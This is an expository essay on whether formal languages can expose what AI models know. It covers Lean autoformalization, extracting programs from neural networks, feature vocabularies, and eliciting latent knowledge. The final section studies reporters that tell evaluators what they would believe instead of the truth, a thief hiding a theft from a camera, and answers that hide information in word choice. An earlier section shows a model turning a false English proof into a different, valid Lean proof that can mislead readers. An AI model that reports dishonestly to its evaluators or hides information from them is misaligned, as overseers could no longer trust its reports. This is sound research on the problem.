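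Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, separated planning from execution. Models first wrote a formal plan for a problem, then either the model worked through the plan in text or a solver executed it. Working through the plan in text was better than answering at once, but the solver generally did better still. Because the plan was the same in both cases, the advantage of the formal route came largely from executing it reliably.

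### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker such as Lean applies to mathematics the strictness that Frege wanted. Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers and assumes that $a$ is twice $m$ (`ha`) and $b$ is twice $n$ (`hb`). The second line is the claim. The third is the proof, a set of instructions to replace $a$ by $2m$ and $b$ by $2n$, and then expand $2(m+n)$ into $2m + 2n$. Both sides are now identical, so the proof is complete. Lean turns these instructions into a detailed proof, and a small core program checks every step against the rules of logic. If the claim were $a + b = 2(m + m)$, the two sides would differ after the substitutions, and Lean would reject the proof.

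Like any proof checker, Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one someone intended. It also lets the keyword `sorry` stand in for a missing proof, so anyone relying on a Lean file has to confirm that it contains no `sorry` and adds no extra assumptions.

Models can find difficult proofs without a formal language. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which worked in formal languages, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later an experimental OpenAI model solved five of six in English without tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The systems and the problems were different, so the scores can't show whether formal languages or English work better for finding proofs.

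Research-level proofs are harder to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten specialist problems, warns that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Formal proofs remove much of the need for that review, which matters most when a model writes more proofs than experts can read.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, links to a public repository that also contains Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT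 Pro's thinking time.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of which had faulty proofs or unclear conditions. That left 719, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

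For the rest, readers have only the written argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says some of the unformalized results may contain mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

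A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or whether anyone can follow the manuscript. Infobae reports complaints about readability. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

### A proof of the result is not a record of the search

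If these models know more mathematics than they can explain, their formal proofs may not reveal it, because a proof has to show only that the result follows from the assumptions. Even a proof that a computer has checked can leave out the failed attempts, the analogy that suggested the right idea, and whatever made the model try one construction before another.

The order of work confirms that the Lean text is not a transcript of the discovery. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalization and verification took another 17. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by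 thezvi, quotes a similar account from OpenAI of ten earlier results, in which the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and it wrote the formal versions afterwards. For the October release, OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

Some systems do search for a proof in Lean itself, and their proofs reveal a little more. In an example from an older system that OpenAI describes, the model first used contraposition, which means proving "if not B, then not A" instead of "if A, then B". It then had to supply a number with a certain property, chose zero, and left the remaining arithmetic to a standard Lean procedure. The proof records these successful moves but not why the network proposed zero, just as a Python program doesn't show why the model wrote it.

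The formal proof may not even follow the English proof it is supposed to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The false proof factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ this gives −1, but $p(0)$ is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

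This is a predictable result of how autoformalization usually works. The model writes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that loop checks whether the proof still follows the reasoning of the English argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by replacing it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step bounds a function by means of another function $F$. To control the first $m$ derivatives of the result, the paper uses $m + 4$ derivatives of $F$:

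$$\lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \le C_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+4}}.$$

The closest statement in the Lean code needs $m + 5$. This assumes more, so the result is weaker and Lean hasn't confirmed the paper's version. In another step, the bound and the proof method both differ between the paper and the code. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

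The second of these steps is a small example of correct content that appears only in the formal version. The paper's bound holds at almost every moment, meaning that any exceptions take up no time in total. The Lean bound is a different one, and it holds at every moment because the Lean proof also shows that the quantity on the left changes continuously. Bastounis and colleagues explain this extra step in one English sentence, so the difference between the texts doesn't show that the step needed a formal language. Nothing suggests that the model already knew the result and couldn't say so. More likely, it did further mathematics during formalization, as Lean rejected each incomplete attempt.

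### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

An English argument can be wrong without affecting the theorem, as long as the theorem's statement is the intended one. A mistranslated statement is worse, because the proof then establishes something else. Bastounis and colleagues give an example that amounts to this. Let $n$ be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, let $r = 1/(n+1)$, and prove that

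$$(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1.$$

The algebra is trivial, but $n$ doesn't exist, because every natural number is the sum of itself and zero. A careful reader would object to the definition. Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, however, returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses it sets $n = 0$ and $r = 1$ without warning, and Lean accepts the proof.

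How often a model mistranslates depends heavily on the material and the target language. In an early test, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), models translated 25.3% of competition problems perfectly into the language of another proof checker, Isabelle. In Kneisel and colleagues' study, the model translated 92.2% of descriptions correctly into NILE and 80.0% into the standard notations. For new context-free patterns, the rates were 71% for NILE and 54% for the standard notations. These descriptions are a sentence or two long, whereas a textbook contains many definitions, and a model could mistranslate any of them.

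In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through that book's statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent, who examined the folder on algebraic geometry, said the translation had apparently succeeded only for results already in Lean's main library. These comments come from an online discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, so they aren't a measured error rate. But Lean had accepted all the declarations, and Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that they matched the books.

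Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always avoid such mistakes. In their general version of the example, deciding whether a number like $n$ exists is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. The theorem applies to a translator that must settle every such case. A translator that doesn't have to settle them could write "suppose that such an $n$ exists" into the formal statement and leave a person to judge whether it does. But people have to notice these assumptions, and the texts are getting longer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, takes up 13 million lines of Lean.

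### From formal records back to English

Translating a formal proof back into English is a useful check only if someone establishes that the new English is accurate. A program can do this in a narrow enough field. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) works with certificates, the records that a verification program produces when it checks a company's procedures. A certificate might list the steps a payment goes through to be approved, with names such as `KYCVerification` and `SanctionsScreening`.

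One small network learned to describe certificates in English, and another learned to rebuild each certificate from its description. A natural language autoencoder has the same arrangement, but here a program can compare the original and the copy fact by fact. A description passes if the rebuilt certificate contains no wrong facts. Of 420 descriptions, 90.0% passed. When large language models did both jobs, the best of 16 combinations was Claude Opus 4.5 paired with itself, at 76.1%.

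Much of the small system's lead comes from repeated attempts. For some kinds of certificate, it produced up to 37 versions of a description and kept the one from which the most of the original certificate could be rebuilt. The large models had one attempt each. With a single setting, the small system passed only 61.7% of the time. The test also counts only wrong facts, so a description that leaves out half the steps can pass. The most common fault, in 20 of the 42 failures, was naming the right steps but giving them the wrong role, such as assigning a step to the wrong part of a proof.

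During training, one measure of the loss stopped improving. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to English, which they think can't fully preserve details such as the exact order of a long list of steps. Their own results make that doubtful, because the second network recovered an average of 98% of the facts in the certificates from the reference descriptions, which are English templates filled in with the names of the steps. English can also preserve the order of any list by numbering it.

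## Can what a network has learned be extracted as a program or formula?

When a model writes code or a proof, readers see only what the model puts into it. Researchers can also derive a formula or program directly from the model's weights and activations. This could recover knowledge the model can't report, because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe itself. So far this method has worked best on very small networks.

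### Addition on a circle

The best-known success involves addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to do this on a clock with 113 hours. Given 100 and 50, it should answer 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these, but it took about 10,000 rounds of training to get nearly all the other pairs right.

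The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle of $b$, two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

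It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a fixed weight. If $c$ is correct, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine has its maximum value of 1.

At frequency 14, leaving out complete turns, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 50 is 70.1°. Their sum, 210.3°, is the angle for 37. But a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the cosine is 1 for 37 and 0.998 for 29 and 45. When the cosines for all five frequencies are added with equal weights, 37 scores 5 and the next-highest answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

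This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network to check that it works this way. The scores depend on ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The loss in this table measures error. A network that treated all 113 answers as equally likely would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
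|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of its 512 internal units with trigonometric formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Removing what the formula leaves out made the network slightly better, while removing what the formula describes made it worse than guessing.

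*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that even this account describes only what the network's middle stage produces, not how the simple operations inside that stage produce it. The formula also doesn't apply to every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different methods. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned to add from pictures.

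Researchers can also describe the method in English: turn both numbers into angles, add the angles, and choose the answer that matches at all five frequencies. The formula's advantage is that they could put it into the network in place of the original parts and measure the result. They could find the formula because they already knew sines and cosines. A method built from unfamiliar functions might have looked like noise.

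### From recurrent networks to automata and Python

Researchers have tried to extract rules from networks since at least the 1990s. Most early work used recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers after each. It usually aimed to turn the network into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a text has an even number of a's needs only two states, "even" and "odd".

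Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions:

1. It asks the network whether it accepts various strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. It compares this automaton with a rough map of the network's internal states.
3. If the two disagree about a string, it runs the network on that string. If the automaton was wrong, the string becomes a new example. If the map was wrong, the algorithm makes the map finer.
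4. It repeats this until the two agree or time runs out.

The researchers generated 54 random rules, trained a network on each, and gave the algorithm 30 seconds per network. It recovered the exact rule in 36 cases.

The algorithm also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, was right on all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the algorithm found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Checking random strings for up to 400 seconds found no such mistake. But the algorithm never produced a usable automaton for this network. The last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples. The researchers therefore couldn't tell what rule the network had learned in place of the intended one.

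Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted Python programs from recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method first looks for the smallest network that can do a task perfectly, then groups its activations into clusters, which often represent whole numbers or bits. A table can then list which cluster follows which. Finally, the method uses symbolic regression to search for the simplest formula that fits the table. Scientists more often use symbolic regression to look for laws behind measurements.

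The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. For the addition of two binary numbers, digit by digit from the right, the heart of the extracted program is:

```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, and `next_a` is the next digit of the sum. The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. Anyone who has learned to add in columns can recognize `b` as the carry, although it isn't labeled in the program. If the network had used an unfamiliar method, the program might have been just as exact but included a variable that nobody could identify.

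Once the researchers had a program, they could use a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing could establish. The proof applies to the network only as far as the program matches it.

The method failed on some tasks because noise in the activations put a few wrong numbers into the table. It failed on others, such as finding the most common number in a list, because the network stored continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. Recurrent networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so the success rate doesn't apply to networks that make mistakes.

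### Decompiling a transformer

Transformers don't pass a single list of numbers from one symbol to the next, so a different kind of program suits them. In 2021 researchers introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror a transformer's. These operations select positions in the text, combine information from them, and calculate something at each position. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a compiler can turn any RASP program into a transformer.

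Converting a transformer into a program is harder than the reverse. Transformer Programs, a method from 2023, avoids this difficulty by restricting the weights during training so that they always correspond to a valid RASP program. Variables can take only a fixed set of values, and each position either reads another position completely or doesn't read it at all. The resulting model is readable, but the method doesn't work on models already trained in the usual way.

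Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers with ordinary training in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translated the whole network into a dialect of RASP. This translation is exact if one of the network's operations can be replaced by a simpler one, which they found was often nearly true. It is also enormous, because every path that information can take through the layers becomes a separate variable. They then deleted every part that had little effect on the output and, where they could, replaced learned tables with standard operations such as "select the previous position".

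The exact translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. The final version had three lines, which count how often each character occurs and output the one with the highest count.

The researchers counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They had trained the networks on strings of fewer than 50 characters, and the results depended heavily on whether a network could also handle longer ones:

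| Tasks | Networks that handled longer strings | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (such as sorting and copying) | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 |
| Recognizing formal languages | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 |

A network that works on strings of any length has probably learned a general procedure, whereas one that fails on longer strings may rely on many separate tricks that no short program can capture. Huang and colleagues therefore see failures to extract a program as a finding about those networks, though they accept that their method can also miss an existing short program.

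A short program can also leave part of the computation unexplained. In the four-line program that checks nested brackets, one line applies a learned function that the method could not replace with a standard operation. The researchers worked out what it does themselves, by looking at its output for sample inputs. They found, for example, that it allows a closing bracket only if more brackets have opened than closed.

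### Programs for the parts of a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) seem to have done the largest recent extraction, in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They studied attention heads, the components that determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position. They recorded the attention patterns of 1,664 heads in four language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, as the models processed simple stories. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 summaries of these patterns and had it write Python functions that predict the patterns from the text alone. The full set of functions cost about $150 to produce, or nine cents per head.

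If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the program's prediction, the match is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two earlier words, and the program gives all the weight to the first. The match is 0.6/1.4, or 43%. With the best program in the library for each head, the average match was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

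The program that best fitted an attention head was rarely the one Claude had written for it. For 99.9% of the heads in TinyLlama, a program written for a different head fitted better. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token of the text, so one simple program can match many of them.

The researchers tested whether the programs could replace heads in the models, starting with the heads that had the best match. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

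However, a model may also perform well when researchers delete a head. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone, so the model could do without the heads that the programs matched most closely. On multiple-choice tests, deletion worked about as well as the programs until roughly a third of TinyLlama's heads, and half of GPT-2's, were gone. A program can therefore closely predict a component's behaviour even when that behaviour has little effect on the model's performance.

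Even a perfect match would cover only part of the model, because the programs describe only where a head attends. The model's own weights still determine what information the head takes from those positions and what the other components do with it.

Another approach is to train language models whose internal workings are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers forced most of a model's weights to zero during training. The set of parts needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well, and deleting those parts severely damaged performance on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. These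 results don't settle whether ordinary models use the same methods as the sparse ones.

### Vocabularies of features

Some methods extract a vocabulary instead of a program. A sparse autoencoder, like a natural language autoencoder, learns to rebuild activations, but it does so from a list of features instead of a text. It approximates an activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0,$$

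where each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. In a common version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes activity, so only a few of the many features are active at once. People or other models then name each feature after the texts that activate it.

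The penalty is necessary because there are usually more features than numbers in an activation. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and there are three features, with directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ spaced 120° apart. The three directions add up to zero, so the activation $2d_2$ equals $d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3$. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the first has a total activity of 2 and the second of 5, so training favours the first. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which small networks stored extra features in overlapping directions like these. But the idea that a network works with the shortest list is an assumption, not a result of the method.

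Features combine only by addition, so the list doesn't explain how the network uses them together. The list can also split a structure that spans several directions into separate features. For example, Pierucci and colleagues describe research that found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate with days, much as the small network did with its 113 numbers. A list with one feature for each day would not reveal the circle unless someone also examined how the features' directions were arranged.

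A concept bottleneck reverses the procedure, because people choose the vocabulary before training. The essay-marking model might first have to score an essay for argument, organisation and grammar, and then calculate the mark from those three scores alone:

$$\text{mark} = w_1 c_{\text{argument}} + w_2 c_{\text{organisation}} + w_3 c_{\text{grammar}}.$$

A teacher who disagrees with the organisation score can change it and see what happens to the mark. But this explanation can be incomplete, because the score may not measure only what its name says, just as names in the model's own Python program could be false. If the organisation score can be any number from 0 to 10, training could lead the model to lower it slightly for non-native speakers. If the model could not pass on extra information this way, it would lose anything useful that the three concepts don't cover.

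In both methods, a unit can match a concept without affecting the output, so, as with a probe, only an intervention can show whether it matters. For example, the first stage of the addition network encodes the two numbers at six frequencies, but the later stages make significant use of only five. A feature for the sixth would follow the input exactly and have a clear mathematical meaning, yet removing the unused frequencies from the network's scores did not worsen its performance.

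### Proving that some inputs are enough

A formal minimal explanation is a set of input features that is provably sufficient for a network's classification. If those features stay fixed, the classification stays the same however the others vary within a chosen range. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would break this guarantee. Such an explanation doesn't describe how the network calculates its output.

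Suppose an essay passes if it meets at least two of three criteria: argument, organisation and grammar. An essay that meets all three has three minimal explanations, because any two criteria are enough. Minimal explanations are hard to find because a program can't check inputs one by one and then discard all those that seem irrelevant. In this example, any one criterion can be ignored, but ignoring two at once could turn the pass into a fail.

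*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search on image classifiers by calculating the most each pixel could help a rival class. If the correct class leads by 6 points and each of 50 pixels could reduce that lead by at most 0.1, the program can release all 50 at once, since together they could reduce it by at most 5. It repeats this with tighter estimates, and an exact but slower program can then remove any pixels that are still unnecessary.

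For one network that recognizes handwritten digits, FAME's final explanations contained 114 of an image's 784 pixels on average and took 34 seconds each to compute. The best earlier method's explanations contained 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. On one of the other three networks compared, FAME's explanations were slightly larger than the earlier method's.

The guarantee is stronger than anything a sparse autoencoder or an extracted program offers, but it covers only one image of a digit and small changes to it, at most 0.05 per pixel. It also doesn't describe what the network knows. For the essay-marking model, a proof might show that 40 particular words were enough to fix the mark at six. The proof would be the same whether the model used those words to judge the argument or to infer the writer's first language.

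### What a short program can leave out

The accuracy and readability of the decompiled network depend on the program's length. The 16-million-line version is nearly exact, but nobody could read it. The three-line version is easy to read, but it had to agree with the network on only 90% of inputs to count as a success. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the same trade-off, since the researchers could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

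How much the last 10% matters depends on what people want to know. Suppose non-native speakers write 5% of the essays a school marks, and the model lowers only their marks. A program that ignores the writer's first language but otherwise matches the model would agree with it on 95% of essays. The program would meet the 90% standard but miss the penalty for non-native speakers, which is what the school most needs to know about. Testing it on essays by non-native speakers would reveal the omission, but someone would first have to suspect the penalty.

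An extracted program can be both exact and readable. Michaud and colleagues extracted two programs from a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list. The first contained lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. Before extracting the second, they simplified the network's internal coordinates without changing what it computed, and the result was `y = a+b+c+d+e`. Some of a network's apparent complexity comes from how it stores information, and this part disappears in better coordinates. But the counting argument about description length implies that no choice of coordinates will help if the task has no short rule.

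Nobody seems to have extracted a program or formula for a frontier language model, or for any large part of one. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but they find it more plausible that it contains small programs for particular tasks. One program they extracted copies a string by finding the previous occurrence of the current character and repeating what came next, and other researchers have found the same mechanism in real language models. The two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 are another example of a small mechanism for a particular task.

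In 2023 Nanda and colleagues saw manual work as a main obstacle to analysing larger models. Writing the programs now costs only nine cents per attention head. It is harder to show that a program describes something the model relies on, and outside researchers can't test this on most frontier models because the companies don't release the weights.

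## Would a formal language make a model report truthfully?

As long as nobody can extract a large model's knowledge as a program, people who want that knowledge have to ask the model. They could demand the answer in a formal language, but an exact statement can still be false. The hardest cases are those where nobody can check what the model knows.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, called the predictor, takes a camera's recording so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

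Some of those actions may let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of it. The predictor has to account for the theft to predict the video accurately, since the screen might tear later. The theft is therefore surplus information, but it can be expressed in natural language, because people understand what a stolen diamond is.

To get at this information, developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could come out of this training. The *direct translator* finds out from the activations what the predictor takes to be happening and puts that into human terms. The *human simulator* looks only at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.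 Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they answer:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and the reporters score the same on those. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes.

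Developers might try to favour the direct translator by penalizing complexity, since it needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But those definitions get longer the more the predictor's model of the world differs from a human's. If it represents the vault as atoms or fields, "the diamond is on the pedestal" may need a very long definition. The human simulator stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring it instead. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they count this as a failure even if real predictors rarely represent the world that way.

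### Writing the answer as a formula

Suppose the reporter must answer with either $\text{Present}(\text{diamond}, t)$ or its negation. The grammar accepts either formula, so both the direct translator and the human simulator can comply. The direct translator writes the first formula if, according to the predictor, the diamond is on the pedestal at time $t$. The human simulator writes it if a person who saw the video would conclude that the diamond is there.

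A more exact definition doesn't help either. If "present" means that the diamond is within ten centimetres of the pedestal's centre, the human simulator predicts whether a person would conclude that it is that close. The reporter learns what to track from the training labels, which come from people watching the video.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. Their set-up already grants most of what an ideal formal language could offer. Every variable has a unique name, every question refers to exactly one variable, and the developers and the AI agree on what the variables are. An answer is honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. An evaluator, who can't observe everything, rewards the AI for answer $a$ to a question about variable $Y$ as follows:

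$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the evaluator's best guess about } Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that is fully capable at this task simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of reporting honestly. For example, suppose an AI learns from an engineer's labels whether pieces of code are correct. It could learn to predict whether the code is correct or whether the engineer will say it is, and these differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. This ambiguity remains even though the code is written in a formal language.

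The second result shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. It also assumes a training method that doesn't favor any AI over another that performs equally well. A method that uses activations might favor some over others. For example, the probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* usually found the right answer when a model had learned to give a wrong one.

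A formal definition would fix the meaning if it referred to the predictor's own variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with one variable for each position in space, which records what is there. If $C_t(p)$ is the content of position $p$ at time $t$, researchers could define

$$\text{Present}(\text{diamond}, t) \;:=\; \exists p \in \text{Pedestal}:\ C_t(p) = \text{diamond}.$$

This is the direct translator written as a formula. To use it, researchers would have to know which activations hold $C_t(p)$, and there may be no fixed place they can point to. *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions by Christiano's Alignment Research Center, describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims in its own internal language. Where it stores a fact depends on which other facts it identified first. Such a predictor would already be using something like a formal language,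 but nobody else could read it.

### What cross-examination can catch

A program can cross-examine formal answers by looking for contradictions, as with the two statements about the essay's mark. Take two moments in the vault, with a theft behind a screen between them. The camera shows the diamond both times. Two rules connect the reporter's answers:

$$\text{Works}(t) \rightarrow \bigl(\text{Shows}(t) \leftrightarrow \text{Present}(t)\bigr)$$

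$$\text{Present}(2) \leftrightarrow \bigl(\text{Present}(1) \wedge \neg\text{Taken}\bigr)$$

The first means that a working camera shows the diamond exactly when it is there. The second means that the diamond is there at the second moment exactly when it was there at the first and nobody took it in between. Here are three possible reports:

| Report | Present at 1, at 2 | Camera works at 1, at 2 | Taken | Result of the check |
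|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes, no | Yes, no | Yes | Consistent |
| Careless false story | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes | Breaks the second rule |
| Careful false story | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No | Consistent |

The program can reject the careless story but not the careful one, and asking more questions of the same kind won't change that. The careful story describes a possible situation in which both rules hold and the camera shows what it did show. Anything that follows from true statements about that situation is also true of it, so a reporter that answers every question as if the situation were real will never contradict itself. Contrast-consistent search had a simple form of this problem, since any way of dividing questions into two groups satisfied its conditions.

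People need new evidence to show that the careful story is false, and a formal report makes clear which evidence would count. If the diamond weighs 50 grams, then $\text{Present}(2)$ implies that a scale under the pedestal still reads 50 grams, so a reading of zero would refute the story. But a thief who expects the scale can leave a piece of glass of the same weight. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too.

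People can also compare answers across similar cases. Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, suggested penalizing reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator would treat the ninth and tenth attempts almost alike, while the human simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that the diamond is safe.

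The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. If developers compare the predictor's activations, the test works only when similar activations represent similar situations. The Alignment Research Center gives the counterexample of a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the text but describes a very different world. A formal language has the same problem, since adding a single $\neg$ negates a statement.

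A formal language would be more useful for another group of proposals, which reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter that answers in English could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. A language with only one way to write each statement would prevent that. But the reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, or perhaps whether someone has tampered with the camera.

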